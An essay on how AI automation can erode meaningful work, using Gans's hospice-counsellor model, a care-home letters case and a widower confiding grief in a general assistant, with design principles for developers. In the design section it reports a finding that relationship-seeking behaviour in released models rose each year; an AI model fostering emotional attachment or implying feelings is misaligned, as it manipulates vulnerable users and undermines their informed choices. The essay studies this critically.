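Suppose a hospice counsellor could earn $30 an hour elsewhere but works for $22, because knowing that patients depend on her is worth $8 an hour to her. A machine that could do her job costs $25 an hour to run, so no hospice wants it. Once everyone knows the machine could replace her, her sense that patients depend on her is worth only $2 an hour, and she needs $28 to stay. The developer can now charge a hospice just under $28 an hour for the machine and make a profit, even though the machine costs more to run than the counsellor was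 paid before it existed. The hospice pays almost $6 more an hour than before and the developer gains less than $3, so together they are worse off.

A second hospice that keeps its counsellor also has to pay $28, a cost that neither the developer nor the hospice that bought the machine bears. If the second hospice already paid its counsellor $27 under an old contract, she would bear $5 of the lost $6. Gans also finds that developers have an extra incentive to automate tasks whose meaning the machine would remove. This can steer them towards meaningful, lower-paid work, and caring jobs are a likely example.

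An earlier version of the paper by Gans distinguishes better technology, which improves what people get, from publicity, which on its own only weakens the human alternative. A developer may profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it. This is a problem for the strategy of persuasion, because advertising that a chatbot outperforms therapists could harm therapists whose clients never use one.

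Gans's results come from a theoretical model, so they don't show how large the loss is. Its size probably depends on what clients want. If patients want a counsellor because a person cares about them, a machine can't do the same job, and the counsellor can still believe her work matters. The loss may be greater in work such as translation, which fewer people insist on keeping human. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that people who value their work for reasons other than money are spread very evenly across occupations and incomes, so a rule that protected only vocations such as nursing would miss many of them.

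*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models another cost that a firm can impose on others. Workers who lose their jobs to automation buy less, which reduces every firm's sales. Suppose a firm saves $10 by automating a task, and all firms together lose $15 in sales. If twenty firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated loses only 75 cents, so it still gains by automating. In this model, falling wages change when the problem appears but don't remove it.

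*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common response to worries about meaning, which is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. That may comfort someone who has lost a job but still has an income. It does little for Gans's counsellor, who works the same hours as before and gets less out of them.

The main danger of public decision-making is that a majority can take away a comfort that a minority wants in private. Voters who have never needed a helpline may also decline to pay for one. Supporters can answer part of this objection, because a city can fund a helpline's night shift without banning the chatbot. But they should not expect consultation to make people like automation. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and Cuellar, 2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers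 in nine countries, found that the prospect of financial incentives improved workers' view of new technologies, but the prospect of more say over their use had no significant effect. The case for giving people a say therefore has to rest on the better or fairer decisions that might result.

### When user, worker and affected person disagree

In a hypothetical care home, the manager wants AI to write the weekly letters to residents' families. Most of the carers are glad to lose the paperwork, though one enjoys it. The families assume the letters come from somebody who sat with their relative that week. A developer selling the software hears mainly from the manager, and can't tell from the manager's satisfaction how the families feel.

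Developers could reasonably weigh these preferences by asking who bears the consequences and who can leave. The manager can buy other software, and a carer can change jobs with some trouble, but a family can't easily move a frail parent. The families therefore have a strong claim to know how the home writes its letters, but not to veto every tool the carers use, such as a spelling checker. The carers' preferences should count for more on their own workload and the parts of the job they value.

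A care home could have AI draft each letter to a resident's family from the carer's notes, with the carer correcting and signing it. It could also let each family choose between a long letter written this way and three lines written by the carer alone. Many families might choose the three lines, since they show that the carer was thinking of their relative.

Individual choice works here because the home can send different letters to different families. But if a victim wants a human judge and the accused wants an AI, the court can't hold both kinds of trial. An employer who lets applicants choose between human and AI screening still has to compare all of them for the same job. When one decision binds everyone, someone has to set a rule, and the people bound by it should help make it.

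### A widower and his wife's phone

A man whose wife has died asks a general assistant how to transfer her car into his name, and the next day how to close her bank account. On the third evening he asks how to cancel her phone contract, and adds that he has put it off because he still calls the number to hear her voicemail greeting.

On all four approaches the assistant should first warn him that cancelling may erase the greeting, and explain how to save it. They differ in what comes next:

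| Approach | That evening | After a month of such evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | offer a sentence of sympathy, and leave the subject unless he continues | listen if he raises it, but never bring it up |
| Improve and persuade | respond as well as a good bereavement counsellor would | check whether he is coping better, and improve the replies |
| Let him choose | ask whether he wants to talk about her or finish the paperwork | ask again on a day when he isn't upset |
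| Decide publicly | follow rules that bereavement services helped to write | give the public figures on how users' preferences have changed |

It is ordinary to go from asking an assistant about paperwork to talking to it about grief, as the widower did. Among the British adults in the study by Kirk and colleagues who had used AI for companionship or emotional support, 68% used general-purpose assistants and only 5% used products made for companionship. The widower never chose a grief counsellor, and most people say they would not choose an AI one. But strict deference to that preference would serve him badly, because if the assistant refused to go on, he might have nobody else to talk to at one in the morning.

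Better replies may not be enough either. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, participants rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones on a 100-point scale, and the gap widened over time. They felt less understood by the AI each week, but also grew sadder about parting from it. So a developer that wants to improve its product for the widower should find out how he is doing months later. If he says he doesn't want to discuss his wife with a machine, arguing with him would be intrusive, however good the AI's replies are.

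Offering the user a choice is kinder, but a menu of options is a cold response to what he has just confided. A sentence of sympathy and one plain question would be enough. His answer may also depend on conversations he has already had, so developers should not treat it as permanent permission.

Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage users in emotional conversations to reach out to people too. Their data give no sign that this works. In the 28-day trial, users whose chatbot gave them support resources more often were more likely to end up choosing AI for personal matters and less likely to choose a human. People with worse problems probably received more referrals, so this doesn't show that referrals make users prefer AI. Suggesting that he play the greeting to his daughter might do more than a standard helpline number, but that would need testing.

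### Design choices that several approaches share

Some choices make sense on more than one of these views, so a developer can adopt them without settling the argument:

- The assistant does the practical task and lets the user open personal subjects. Deference and individual choice both require this. Supporters of persuasion give up little by it, because AI support has no clear advantage for people who didn't want it.
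- A user can tell the assistant to stick to practical matters, and it remembers. This respects refusals of principle without asking anyone to defend them.
- The assistant never claims feelings or a life of its own. Deference rules this out, and informed choice and honest persuasion both depend on the user knowing the truth. Companies seem to be moving the other way. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that behaviour that seeks a relationship with the user rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.
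- Human help stays within easy reach, and the assistant suggests a particular person where it can. Without a real alternative, the user has no choice to make.
- The company asks people whom they would turn to before they start confiding in the assistant and again months later, including those who have stopped using it. It doesn't rely on immediate ratings, which overestimated how much Kirk and colleagues' participants would like a warm AI later on.
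- When a company says that its product outperforms human professionals, it publishes the evidence and explains what the comparison left out. Honest persuasion requires this, and Gans's model gives a reason to avoid publicity that does nothing to improve the service.

Supporters of public decision would go further and make companies help pay for the human services that their products draw people away from. In Gans's model, a developer can profit from an invention that leaves people worse off overall, which lends some support to such a charge. Supporters of individual choice would probably object that the widower would be paying more for the assistant to keep open a helpline he never rings.
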